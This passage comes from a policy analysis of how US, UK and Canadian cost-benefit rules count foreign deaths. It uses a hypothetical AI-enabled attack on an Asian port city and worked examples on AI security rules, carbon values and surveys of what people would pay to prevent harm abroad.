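The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, objected to relying on international obligations at all. It argued that a treaty creates an obligation only if Congress has agreed to it, and that the obligation is then a domestic one. OMB replied that other instruments, such as executive agreements, can also create international obligations, and cited a line of Supreme Court cases. That reply doesn't fully cover the duty to prevent harm, which rests mainly on custom and court decisions. It also offers little support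 for relying on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the United States signed in 2024, because a signature alone does not bind a country to carry out a treaty.

Other commenters said that an agency's own statute might forbid it from considering people abroad. OMB distinguished the factors an agency may use to set a standard from the effects it may report in an analysis under Executive Order 12866. A statute that limits the agency to domestic factors would not necessarily prevent it from estimating foreign deaths, but could prevent it from relying on them to justify the rule.

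### When an agency could omit the American figure

The draft said it was "generally appropriate" for an agency that put global effects in its primary analysis to add a supplementary analysis of the effects on US citizens and residents. The agency could omit the supplement if it could not separate those effects "in a practical and reasonably accurate manner", or if showing them separately would probably mislead or confuse readers.

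Several commenters wanted OMB to delete the exceptions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers, said an agency could always approximate the American share from the US share of world output or population. OMB agreed that such approximations were feasible but said some would not be reasonably accurate. For example, the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and produces roughly a quarter of its output. If 40,000 people died in the port city case and 200 of them were American, the population method would give an estimate of 1,600 American deaths and the output method about 10,000.

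OMB edited the clause for clarity before issuing the final text. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that the final text kept the exception for effects that an agency could not practically separate. In its explanation, OMB also defended the idea that a separate figure for Americans could mislead. If foreign deaths damage American security, a table of "effects on Americans" that leaves them out will understate what Americans lose.

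An agency would have had trouble using either exception for a localized attack, because it could estimate how many Americans lived in the port city and how much American companies imported through it, and could describe the diplomatic damage in a note below the table. But if a catastrophe disrupted dozens of countries at once, the agency might have no reliable way to separate American losses from foreign ones.

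### Primary total or supplement

Viscusi and another peer reviewer, Glenn Blomquist, accepted that global estimates could be useful but wanted them kept in an optional supplement. Some industry groups asked OMB to require a global estimate every time, though never as the primary analysis. OMB rejected both proposals. It said that a global estimate would waste effort for a rule with trivial effects abroad, and that no single policy on which analysis should be primary would suit every rule.

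The dispute matters most when the domestic and global totals have opposite signs. For example, a security rule for AI developers might cost Americans $180 million a year and people abroad $120 million, while preventing expected losses of $100 million a year to Americans and $500 million to people abroad. The rule would have a net cost of $80 million a year if the agency counted only Americans, but a net benefit of $300 million if it counted everyone. Both sides would have let the agency publish both numbers, but they disagreed about which one it could report as the rule's net benefit.

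Viscusi gave three reasons for putting the American number first. The stated purpose of a statute is often to benefit the "Nation". Officials cannot judge how a rule affects different groups of Americans unless they know its effects on Americans. And a single global total hides the values that analysts have assigned to deaths in different countries. He noted that the EPA, in its 2022 work on the social cost of carbon, used the US value of a statistical life for American deaths and adjusted it by income for deaths elsewhere.

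That last point greatly affects the port city example. Suppose the US value is $10 million, average income in the city's country is a fifth of American income, and the value falls in proportion to income. Each death there then counts for $2 million, a foreign weight of 0.2. If an attack would kill 40,000 people and the rule lowers its yearly chance by one in 10,000, the rule prevents four expected deaths a year. That yearly benefit is $40 million at the American value and $8 million at the adjusted one. So a global primary analysis could include these deaths and still give them little influence on the total.

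Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023), in *Comment Letter*, recommended country-level measures of this kind for rules with global effects, because such measures reflect what people in each country would pay. They also wanted agencies to report both domestic and global results whenever a rule had significant effects of both kinds.

A more practical complaint was that people outside the United States bear almost none of the costs of its rules, so counting them could only make regulation look better. OMB replied that foreign factories and shareholders do bear some of the costs, and that regulatory actions can harm people abroad as well as help them. A global analysis would count the harm abroad against a rule that increases a global pollutant. Likewise, if an agency repealed a security rule for AI models, a global analysis would count the extra deaths abroad against the repeal, while an analysis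 limited to Americans could show only the developers' savings.

### What the Legal Priorities Project asked for

The Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI, sent OMB a comment that directly addressed catastrophic risk. In a published version, *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) supported the draft's approach to global effects and wrote mostly about time and probability. They welcomed a footnote in the draft that encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations.

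They asked OMB to strengthen it by setting a minimum time frame for analysis. The draft told agencies to cover all "important" effects that were "likely" to result from a rule, and Winter and colleagues wanted both words defined so that they clearly included catastrophic and existential threats of very low probability. They also asked for:

- more guidance on irreversible outcomes, with the release of an advanced AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as one example;
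- a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm, so that a loss in the distant future would count as much as one today;
- an analysis of how each rule affects different groups, including future generations;
- full review of any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, even if the rule looked minor.

OMB adopted little of this. It told agencies to carry an analysis far enough into the future to capture effects that could change a decision, but set no minimum number of years. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reported that OMB left agencies free to decide when to analyse effects on different groups and which groups to include. The ordinary discount rate rose from 1.7 percent in the draft to 2 percent in the final text. The Center's list of notable changes to the guidance on scope includes no new definition of "important" or "likely" and no change to the footnote.

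The definition of "likely" would have mattered most for deaths abroad. An official who thought that an attack with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 was not "likely" could have dropped it from the analysis before anyone considered whose deaths count. The footnote would not have prevented this in the port city case, because the footnote concerned people in the future and the victims in that case are alive now.

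### What an agency can still use

The four contexts lapsed with the 2023 Circular. Under the restored 2003 text, an agency can still use some of the economic arguments behind them, but only to find benefits to Americans.

Reciprocity is the clearest case. Viscusi, who opposed a global primary analysis, wrote that if other countries act because the United States has acted, the value to Americans "is a domestic benefit that should be recognized." Suppose a rule costs Americans $300 million a year and prevents $200 million in expected losses to Americans from American models. Matching controls in China would save Americans another $400 million a year. If the rule raises the chance of those controls by *q*, its net benefit is 200 + 400*q* − 300 million dollars a year, and it breaks even when *q* is 0.25. If *q* is 0.1, the rule has a net cost of $60 million a year. The September talks are far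 too little evidence for a figure of 0.25, but an agency could publish the formula and let readers judge.

Viscusi would also count Americans' altruism towards people abroad as a domestic benefit, though an agency would need a survey or similar evidence to estimate it.

The arguments about proxies and national interests still apply, but more narrowly. An agency can use a ratio from past pandemics to help estimate American deaths, as long as it counts only those deaths. If a disaster abroad would oblige the United States to send troops or emergency aid, the agency can include the cost to American taxpayers in the main total and describe the diplomatic damage in words.

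The foreign deaths would have to go on a separate line, and an agency could support including that line by citing former officials whom a Republican White House would find hard to dismiss. Graham, who ran OIRA when it issued the 2003 text, signed the Fraas letter asking for both domestic and global results. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA later under the same president, published her comments on the draft as Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*. OMB listed her both among the commenters who found the new guidance on people abroad "generally reasonable" and among those who wanted a separate American estimate every time. An agency would satisfy both Graham and Dudley if it put the American total first and the deaths abroad beneath it.

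## The UK rule that counts residents

Chapter 6 of the UK government's Green Book limits every appraisal, its term for this kind of analysis, to "UK society", meaning "all residents of the United Kingdom". Visitors and "potential residents" don't count. Officials may sometimes include people who live outside the country, but the only example given is "service personnel posted overseas". The rule on scope makes no provision for listing deaths abroad on a separate line, as a US agency can.

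Nationality makes no difference under this rule, so an Indian nurse who lives in Leeds counts in full. If a British engineer had settled in the Asian port city and died in the attack, her death would probably not count, whereas an American engineer's death would count in the main US total on the better reading of the 2003 text. The exception might cover the British engineer, but its example suggests people whom the government has sent abroad, which would easily include a diplomat but probably not a retired couple in Spain. An official could extend the exception to tens of thousands of foreign dockworkers only by calling them part of UK society, which no ordinary reading allows.

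The American text leaves the German tourist's case open, but under the UK rule on visitors, his death would fall outside the appraisal if he died in Manchester instead of Ohio. Refugees from the port city who might later settle in Britain are potential residents, so their losses in the attack don't count either.

Within the UK, officials have to consider effects outside their own area. If a council in Leeds expects its project to have significant effects in Glasgow, it should describe and estimate them, and it can show them separately from the effects on Leeds. The scope rule contains no similar instruction for effects abroad, such as in Rotterdam.

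Indirect domestic effects still count, such as a British-owned London insurer's payouts for the port, but officials would have to trace them to particular businesses and households. They couldn't use an estimate of the fall in national output instead, because the Green Book tells them not to use changes in gross domestic product to compare options.

### Objectives that reach beyond Britain

Ministers can give weight to foreign lives before anyone adds up costs and benefits. The Green Book lets ministers choose the objectives, and officials must drop any option that doesn't meet them before comparing the rest in detail.

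Suppose officials are considering two rules for British AI developers. One makes developers block dangerous requests from users in Britain and costs £20 million a year. The other makes them protect their models from theft and costs £60 million a year. Each would prevent £70 million a year in expected losses to British residents. The first rule therefore has the higher net benefit, £50 million a year against £10 million. But if the minister's objective is to stop criminals from using British models to kill large numbers of people anywhere, the first rule does not meet it, because it would not stop a thief from running a stolen model in Asia. Officials would then recommend the second rule, although the deaths it prevents abroad are not counted in its £10 million net benefit.

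This works only if a minister chooses such an objective. A minister who wants to protect the British public can choose a narrower one, and officials have no grounds to object under the scope rule.

### What changed in 2026

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2022)* defined UK society a little more loosely, as "generally" including residents and excluding visitors and potential residents. Its passage on scope also began "When considering proposals from a UK perspective", which implied that officials might sometimes take another perspective. The 2026 edition drops "generally" and applies the definition to all appraisals. It also says that including people abroad "may sometimes be reasonable", where the 2022 edition called it "sometimes reasonable".

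The Treasury rewrote much of the Green Book, so it may only have meant to tidy the wording. Even so, the change weakens the case for a department that wants to count foreign deaths from an AI disaster. That case was already weak under the old wording, where it rested mostly on the word "generally".

### Why foreign aid counts and an AI rule does not

Official Development Assistance (ODA) is the internationally agreed category of government aid whose main purpose is the economic development and welfare of poorer countries. When a proposal's objective is to provide ODA to a foreign country, officials should include the costs and benefits to that country in the appraisal, so its people have standing in the main total. The 2022 edition had a shorter version of this exception. The current text adds that officials should also include any relevant effects on the United Kingdom and ask the Foreign,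 Commonwealth and Development Office for further guidance.

An AI safety regulation would not normally qualify as aid, even if most of the people it saved lived in a poor country. Aid is given to a recipient, but a rule requiring a London developer to protect its model from theft gives nothing to the port city or its government. The rule's purpose is also safety rather than development.

Whether the exception applies therefore depends on the policy the government chooses, even when the victims are the same. Suppose Britain used its aid budget to train the port city's engineers to restore power after a cyberattack, and the training prevented four expected deaths a year. Officials would count those deaths, but not if a security rule for British developers prevented them instead. If the port city were in Japan, which is too rich to receive ODA, officials would not count the deaths in either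 case.

A government could combine the two policies and claim the exception for the aid. But it would be hard to argue that announcing the rule on the same day as a training grant makes the rule itself aid.

### Carbon emissions and the cost of a target

Greenhouse gas emissions are the main worldwide harm that British officials include in the total. When a policy changes emissions, they multiply the change in tonnes by a standard carbon value and add the result to the other costs and benefits. *Carbon valuation* (2025), a post by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently reviews the evidence in impact assessments, gives a central value of £273 a tonne for 2025, in 2022 prices. It cites an assessment that showed £153 million in carbon savings from changes to a scheme promoting low-carbon heating.

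The £273 is an estimate of what it costs to cut emissions enough to meet climate targets, not of the damage a tonne does. Until 2009 the government based its figure on damage, using £25.50 a tonne for 2007 from the Stern Review, an official study of the economics of climate change. The Department of Energy and Climate Change announced the new approach in *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009). It pointed out that published estimates of the damage ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon. The models left out some consequences, such as mass migration from flooded countries, and nobody knew how to value the tipping points at which warming might become catastrophic.

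Under the replacement, the government first adopts a target for emissions. Analysts then rank the available ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive, and go down the list until the combined cuts meet the target. The cost per tonne of the last cut they need becomes the carbon value.

The 2009 figures show that the carbon value depends on the targets, not the damage. A tonne emitted in 2020 was valued at £25 if it came from an industry in the European emissions trading system and £60 if it came from elsewhere in the economy, though both would warm the planet equally. The central value for 2030 was £70 in the 2009 figures and £280 in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021). Inflation accounts for only a small part of that rise. Between the two estimates, Britain joined the Paris Agreement and replaced its target of an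 80 percent cut by 2050 with net zero.

However, the department based the 2021 values partly on the estimated worldwide cost of keeping warming to about 1.5°C. It took the middle result from a set of international models, £326 a tonne for 2040, and calculated values for other years using growth of 1.5 percent a year. This path is flatter than the global one because Britain plans to cut its emissions early. The values therefore reflect a global goal that Britain has accepted, but they are still based on the cost of cutting emissions.

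### Harm abroad without standing abroad

The carbon method can fit a rule that counts only residents. If the law limits Britain's emissions, a tonne cut by one policy saves someone else in Britain the cost of cutting a tonne. That saving goes to British households and firms, so an analyst can count it without counting benefits to people abroad.

Yet the sum is far larger than the climate damage that British residents would suffer. Suppose a tonne does £200 of damage worldwide and Britain bears 3 percent of it. A value that covered only British damage would be £6 a tonne, and the heating scheme's £153 million in carbon savings would shrink to about £3 million.

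The treatment of emissions in other countries is harder to reconcile with a rule that counts residents. *Valuation of energy use and greenhouse gas (GHG) emissions* (2023), from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, gives the example of a recycling scheme that reduces Britain's imports of paper from countries with no carbon price. The scheme cuts emissions by 200,000 tonnes a year in Britain and 120,000 tonnes abroad. Analysts value both cuts at £265 a tonne in 2023, which gives about £53 million for the cut in Britain and £32 million for the cut abroad.

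The argument from avoided costs doesn't work for the £32 million. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leaves emissions from making imported goods out of the national inventory, so cutting them doesn't let anyone in Britain avoid another cut. Officials still count the reduction in global harm at its full standard value, whether or not any resident gains. They only have to do this where it is appropriate, possible and proportionate to the work involved, and the department suggests considering separate assessments of British and global emissions. Even so, this is the closest the British guidance comes to counting harm to the whole world in a domestic appraisal.

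Risks to people abroad influenced the carbon value at an earlier stage, when the government was choosing its emissions target. According to the Department of Energy and Climate Change, the Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser, recommended the original 80 percent cut after considering risks to the whole planet. It wanted to keep likely warming close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C below 1 percent, because 4°C could be catastrophic in ways that were very difficult to value. Parliament put the 80 percent target into law. Analysts who apply the carbon value to a boiler regulation today don't have to estimate deaths in Bangladesh or decide how much weight to give them.

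In the United States, OMB treated uncertainty about climate damage as a reason to stop valuing emissions, whereas British officials saw it as a reason to find a different number to value them with.

### What an AI target would need

An equivalent for AI would need a binding limit on some measurable risk of harm anywhere in the world. Suppose Parliament defined one unit of risk as a one-in-100,000 chance each year that a model developed in Britain causes at least 1,000 deaths, in any country. Suppose also that the current risk is 30 units and the law requires developers to cut it to 10. Officials identify three ways to do it.

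| Measure | Units of risk it could remove | Cost per unit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better protection of models from theft | 10 | £2 million |
| Checks on customers who want high-risk uses | 8 | £5 million |
| Outside testing before release | 6 | £12 million |

To remove 20 units, developers need the first two measures in full and two units from outside testing. The last unit costs £12 million, so that becomes the standard value of a unit. If a new rule on incident reporting removed two units, its appraisal would show a benefit of £24 million a year, because developers could do without the outside testing. Analysts would not need to know where the victims lived or put a value on their deaths.

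The value would also depend on the target. If Parliament relaxed the requirement from 20 units to 15, developers could meet it with the first two measures, and the standard value would fall to £5 million. The same rule would prevent as many deaths as before, but its calculated benefit would be only £10 million.

Measurement would be the hardest part. An analyst can estimate carbon emissions by multiplying the fuel burned by a published factor, and a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. No comparable method exists for estimating the chance that an AI model helps to kill 1,000 people, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Parliament could instead limit something that inspectors can check, such as the number of powerful models that fail a security standard. That would make the target enforceable, but analysts would still have to guess how failed inspections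 relate to deaths.

The costs would change quickly too. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero planned to review its carbon values every five years. AI developers release new models every few months, and a safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next, so officials would have to redo the list of measures much more often.

An AI target is still possible. Parliament passed a law limiting emissions without waiting for an agreed estimate of climate damage, and the advisers' 1 percent ceiling on the chance of 4°C of warming was a judgment about how much risk of catastrophe to accept. But a ministerial speech about AI safety, or a voluntary promise by developers, would not require anyone in Britain to cut anything, so analysts would have no cost from which to derive a value.

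### National security

A disaster abroad can also count in a British appraisal as a threat to national security. The UK government uses that term for effects on its ability to protect "UK citizens and interests", including through defence, energy, food, cyber security and public safety. The word "citizens" makes this wider than the scope rule in one respect, because it includes the British engineer who had settled in the port city.

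Suppose the port supplies parts for Royal Navy ships, and its closure keeps two ships out of service for a year. This harms Britain, so it belongs in the appraisal. But the Green Book gives national security as its example of an effect that officials generally cannot express in money. They would describe the harm in words, or in numbers such as ship-days lost, in a summary table beside the monetary total. The description could include the deaths as evidence of how badly the attack had damaged an ally. Neither the deaths nor, usually, the security harm would add to the monetary total.

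Officials can still test whether an unpriced benefit would be large enough to justify a rule by working out the switching value, which here is the amount the security benefit would have to be worth for the rule to break even. If a rule costs £60 million a year and prevents £25 million in losses that officials can price, the security benefit must be worth at least £35 million a year. Officials then have to explain, using past evidence, whether that is likely. For a naval supply chain, they might look at what the Ministry of Defence has paid to replace a lost supplier. There is no past case of an AI attack that kills 40,000 people, so officials would have to argue by analogy.

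Another method avoids putting a monetary value on security. Officials typically appraise defence proposals by cost-effectiveness. They estimate only the costs in money and compare them with a benefit measured some other way. If ministers had already decided that Britain must be able to withstand a certain kind of AI attack, officials could look for the cheapest way to achieve that. A safety rule might then go ahead without showing a net benefit in pounds, and the foreign deaths would matter only as far as they had influenced the ministers' decision.

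Like the national-interest condition in the 2023 US text, this route helps victims least when they live in a poor country with few links to the regulating one. Criminals who had used a stolen model there might use it against Britain next, which is a good reason to adopt the rule. But the benefit in that case is preventing deaths among British residents, which officials can count in the ordinary way.

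### AI developers with foreign owners

The scope rule is based on where people live and has no provision for who owns a company, though ownership matters for the cost of an AI rule. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American and has shareholders around the world.

Suppose a rule costs a London AI developer £60 million a year, and 80 percent of that cost falls on shareholders and customers abroad. A strict count of residents would include only £12 million. If officials enter the full £60 million because the company operates in Britain, they repeat the uneven counting that OMB found in American analyses, because they include the rule's costs to foreigners but not the lives it would save abroad.

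Entering the whole amount could turn an AI rule's net benefit into a net cost, though officials will probably be tempted to do it. The Green Book does accept a similar shortcut for goods that the government buys from abroad. Officials needn't strip foreign taxes out of the prices of those goods, because the work would be disproportionate and wouldn't improve the decision.

A department could avoid this by publishing both figures and saying who it assumes will bear the cost. The Regulatory Policy Committee looks for transparency and consistency when it reviews carbon figures and other effects on society, so it would have good reason to ask for both figures.

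### No frontier AI bill so far

Britain has no law or bill on the most powerful AI models, so officials have nothing to apply these rules to. The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to legislate for the developers of such models, but its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill. Departments usually publish an impact assessment with the legislation it covers, so there is no assessment to examine either.

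When a bill does come, its assessment may not estimate the deaths an AI rule might prevent. British bills often let ministers make detailed regulations later, and officials can't estimate the cost of requirements that nobody has written. The first British figures for those deaths could therefore appear with the regulations, which Parliament usually debates only briefly and cannot normally amend.

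## The Canadian rule and the value Canadians place on harm abroad

Canada's guidance, like the British Green Book, normally leaves foreigners abroad out of the count. Unlike the Green Book, it makes an exception when Canadians care about what happens to people in another country. A department should then include the harm there at the value Canadians place on it. Deaths abroad from an AI catastrophe could therefore enter the main total, but how much they would add depends on that value, which the guidance doesn't supply.

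The exception is in section 4.1 of the 2022 public edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada’s Cost-Benefit Analysis Guide for Regulatory Proposals*. A notice on the Government of Canada's *Requirements for developing, managing and reviewing regulations* page refers readers to GCwiki, a federal government wiki, for the most current version. The Secretariat's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* page there lists guidance last revised in February 2024, presumably the same guide. The rule on standing hardly changed between 2019 and 2022. The 2019 French version, *Guide d’analyse coûts-avantages pour le Canada*, differs mainly in leaving businesses off its list of Canadian institutions. But the 2024 revision could have changed the rule, so a department should check the wiki before relying on the 2022 wording.

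### Who counts as Canadian

The guide counts costs and benefits to "Canadians", which it defines as "the Canadian community as a whole". This covers citizens, people who live in Canada, and Canadian institutions such as governments, Indigenous groups, businesses and non-government organizations. Among residents, it names permanent residents, temporary residents, refugees in Canada and temporary foreign workers.

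A Canadian engineer who had settled in the Asian port city would count, because the guide includes citizens and doesn't require them to live in Canada. The case for counting the German tourist is stronger in Canada than in Britain or the United States. Canadian immigration law treats visitors as a class of temporary resident, so if he died in a Toronto hospital that had lost power, a department would have good grounds for including his death. The argument against including it is that the guide describes these people as "residing in Canada", which suggests a longer stay.

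A woman who fled the port city and reached Canada as a refugee would have standing too, but her brother who stayed behind would not. Because she has standing, the analysis should include what she would pay to keep him alive, which might be a great deal. Nearly a quarter of people living in Canada in 2021 were born abroad, so many Canadians have relatives who could die in a disaster overseas.

Foreigners can also appear in a Canadian analysis without having standing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's policy lists "trading partners" among the stakeholders in a regulation, and the guide requires departments to decide whether each stakeholder group has standing. Only effects that have standing and a dollar value can go into the net benefit. The guide doesn't forbid reporting other effects, so a department could list expected deaths abroad beside the total.

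### Foreign firms and criminals

To decide whether a business is Canadian, the guide suggests borrowing from tax law and considering whether the firm regularly or continually does business in Canada. The deciding factor is where the firm makes its contracts or, if that is unclear, where the operations that produce its profits take place. Courts have also considered other facts about firms based abroad. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's French version of the guide lists twelve, including where the firm has employees, a branch or a bank account and where it performs its services.

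Suppose a California AI developer has a Toronto office, signs contracts there with Canadian hospitals and runs its models for them in a Quebec data centre. The developer would probably count as Canadian, even if all its shareholders lived in the United States. If a rule cost its Canadian business $50 million a year, the department could count the whole amount as a cost. A US analysis would include only the part borne by Americans in its main total.

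The Canadian test is easier to apply because a department can find an office more easily than it can trace shareholders. But the department is likely to count harms unevenly. It counts an American shareholder's loss in full if the developer does enough business in Canada, but counts a dockworker's death in the port city only up to the amount Canadians would pay to prevent it.

The guide also lets a department deny standing to people whose activities break Canadian law, even if they are Canadian. Its example is the costs that a rule against money laundering imposes on launderers. Suppose a gang in Hamilton uses an AI system to break into a Toronto company and collects a $5 million ransom. If the gang had standing, its gain would cancel the company's loss, so preventing the payment would count as no net benefit. If the gang has no standing, preventing the payment counts as a $5 million benefit.

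It is somewhat unclear how far this goes, because the wording is that "standing can be denied" to the person or group. The money-laundering example supports a narrower reading, in which a department ignores only the profits of the crime. The department would then still count the death of a Canadian fraudster in a blackout.

### The OECD recommendation and the AI convention

Before giving its own definition, the guide quotes a recommendation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy. The OECD's basic rule is to count all nationals. It would also count non-nationals where the policy relates to an international context with "a treaty of some kind", such as acid rain or global warming, or where there is "some accepted ethical reason" to count them.

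The guide's own definition contains neither condition. It covers more people inside Canada than the OECD's basic rule does, because it includes foreign residents, but it is more restrictive about people abroad. A treaty doesn't give them standing, and an ethical reason counts only to the extent that Canadians would pay to act on it. An official applying the OECD's wording could treat preventing mass murder as an accepted ethical reason and include all 40,000 deaths in the port city. Under the guide, the same official would have to find out how much Canadians would pay to prevent those deaths.

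The Secretariat's choice to quote the recommendation gives a department only a weak argument, because the definition that follows applies "for the purpose of this guide", and departments have to adhere to the guide.

Even if the treaty condition applied, it would fit AI poorly. The most relevant treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign after it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada signed in February 2025. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Signing doesn't bind Canada or the United States to carry out the convention, although the OECD's phrase "a treaty of some kind" may be broad enough to cover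 a treaty that a country has only signed.

The convention requires countries to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks to all three. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the convention's obligations or take other measures. The convention doesn't cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and countries needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security.

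A rule that protected commercial AI models from theft could serve the convention's aims, since an attack that killed 40,000 people would destroy their right to life. But the OECD's examples concern treaties about cross-border harm. In their 1991 Air Quality Agreement, for instance, Canada and the United States each promised to cut the emissions that cause acid rain in the other. The AI convention contains no comparable promise to protect people in other countries. It builds on human rights duties that a state owes mainly to people within its own jurisdiction. A department would have to read "relates to" broadly to count the port city's residents on this basis.

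### What Canadians would pay to prevent deaths abroad

The guide says that where Canadians value effects on non-residents or other countries, a department "should" include those effects at the value Canadians place on them. Its example is a rule against money laundering that reduces the money people send to poorer countries. If poverty there rises and Canadians value reducing it, the extra poverty is a cost of the rule.

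The Canadian rule is firmer than the restored US text, which at most allows foreign effects to be reported separately. It also makes something close to Viscusi's advice on altruism an official instruction. The example shows that the instruction can either strengthen or weaken the case for a rule. If a Canadian AI rule delayed a useful medical model for hospitals in Nairobi, and Canadians cared about the patients, the delay would count against the rule.

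Under the guide, Canadians in effect set the weight given to harm abroad. In the earlier example, a rule prevents four expected deaths a year in the port city. The guide's value of a statistical life is $6.5 million in 2007 Canadian dollars, or about $9.6 million in 2025 prices, so preventing four Canadian deaths would be worth $38.4 million. Canada has about 16 million households, and the value of preventing the four deaths abroad depends on what the average household would pay each year for the rule's protection of the port city.

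| Payment per household, per year | Total for Canada, per year | Foreign weight |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.6 million | 0.04 |
| $1.00 | $16 million | 0.42 |
| $2.40 | $38.4 million | 1 |

Small differences in what people say they would pay can therefore decide whether an AI rule shows a net benefit. Even a modest-sounding average answer of $10 would imply that preventing a death abroad is worth more than four times as much as preventing one in Canada. Most economists would conclude that the households had answered a different question, perhaps whether they approved of saving lives.

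### Surveys, donations and aid

The guide allows surveys for effects that have no market price and no useful substitute for one. The usual method is contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a change and ask whether people would pay a stated amount for it. The guide describes in-person interviews as the most reliable, though expensive. It warns that people may answer dishonestly to influence the policy, may be unsure what they would pay, or may misunderstand the question.

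Another problem with a survey about AI deaths abroad is that people's answers often barely change with the size of the benefit. In a well-known test from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in waste-oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If Canadians reacted similarly to deaths abroad, they might offer $5 a year to prevent four expected deaths and about the same to prevent 400. The department's estimate of the value per death would then be about a hundred times higher from the first question than from the second, although both measured the same concern.

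A department could instead try to infer the value from what Canadians already spend. The guide allows a similar method for environmental damage. If people voluntarily pay to avoid a loss, avoiding it must be worth at least that much to them. Private donations fit this reasoning better than government aid, because taxpayers can't opt out. Donations still set only a minimum for the value, since a person who donates $50 might have been willing to give $200.

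Aid budgets suggest a very low weight on foreigners' welfare. Canada's aid in 2024 was about a third of one percent of its national income. In *The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution* (2005), Wojciech Kopczuk, Joel Slemrod and Shlomo Yitzhaki used American aid spending to infer how much the United States valued the welfare of people in the poorest countries. They found that it could be as little as 1/2,000 of the value placed on an American's welfare, unless the government expected much of the aid to be wasted. At that weight, a Canadian analysis would value the four deaths in the port city at about $19,000 a year.

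That figure is a poor guide to what Canadians would pay to prevent an AI attack. It concerns income in the poorest countries, not deaths in a large Asian city, and it comes from another government's budget. More importantly, many people think they have a stronger duty to stop their own country's companies from enabling a massacre than to relieve poverty they didn't cause. Aid spending can't capture that difference, but researchers could measure it by asking some survey respondents about a model stolen from a Canadian developer and others about one stolen elsewhere.

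One further instruction could keep the value low even after a successful survey. In its discussion of environmental damage, the guide says that a department with figures for both willingness to pay and the cost of avoiding the damage should use the lower one. Suppose Canadians would pay $16 million a year to prevent the four deaths, but Canada could prevent the same deaths by paying $2 million a year for backup power in the port city. A department that applied the instruction to AI would count only $2 million a year as the rule's benefit. This makes some sense, since nobody should spend $16 million on protection that is available for $2 million, but it is fair only if Canada would actually pay for the backup power.

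### Counting the same concern twice

Including altruism in a cost-benefit analysis can count one gain twice. Suppose a security rule gives a man in the port city protection worth $100 a year to him but raises the price of an AI service he uses by $90, so he gains $10. A woman in Toronto cares how well off he is overall and would pay 20 cents for every dollar he gains, so the rule is worth $2 to her.

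If a survey described only the protection and not the higher price, she would offer $20, and the department would overstate the rule's value to her tenfold. The survey therefore has to describe the rule's costs to foreigners as well as its benefits. But if she cares only about his survival and not about his bills, $20 is the right figure. Economists call this paternalistic altruism, because she cares about one part of his life more than his own choices would suggest.

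The department would make a different error if it gave the man standing and added his $10 to her $2, because her $2 is a reaction to his $10. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006), the economist Theodore Bergstrom showed that when people care about one another's overall welfare, analysts should usually leave that concern out and add up only what each person would pay for their own benefit. Otherwise they would also have to count everyone's concern about everyone else's costs.

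The Canadian rule mostly avoids this second error, because it counts the woman's concern but not the man. A department would make the error if it included the port city's deaths in the total, at some weight for foreign deaths, and then added what Canadians would pay to prevent them, so it has to choose one method.

The survey also has to separate concern for foreigners from fear for oneself. Someone who offers $5 a year to prevent an AI attack in Asia may be partly worried that the same criminals could attack Vancouver next. If the department has already counted the rule's effect on that risk under deaths at home, part of the $5 counts it again. The survey could reduce this overlap by telling people to assume that Canada is safe, though some wouldn't believe it.

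### When nobody has a figure

If a department can't find a usable value for Canadians' concern about harm abroad, it leaves that concern out of the net benefit and reports it only in words or as a number of deaths. Departments do the same with other benefits fairly often. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Annual Report to Parliament for the 2024 to 2025 Fiscal Year* (2025), the federal cabinet made 29 regulations with significant costs that year. Departments put both costs and benefits in dollars for 21 of them, and only costs for seven. The remaining one was exempt from the usual requirements.

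Ten of the 29 had higher costs than benefits in dollars, and the government adopted them anyway. The Secretariat explains that such a result usually means a department described some benefits in words. A Canadian AI rule could therefore go ahead with a net cost in dollars and a written description of deaths abroad. The Secretariat would accept that description in place of a dollar figure only if it was satisfied that there were "legitimate obstacles" to producing one. A department could hardly meet that test by saying that it hadn't run a survey, since the guide explains how to run one.

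### Greenhouse gases and the argument from non-exclusion

Greenhouse gases are the one case in which the guide counts harm to the whole world at its full value. It says that analyses don't typically include global benefits, but that "no country can exclude any other from the benefits of climate change regulation", or from the costs of climate change. The guide therefore considers it appropriate to use the social cost of greenhouse gases, which measures damage everywhere. A later passage requires this, as does the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's policy. Departments that measure the costs or benefits of emissions must use the figures from Environment and Climate Change Canada.

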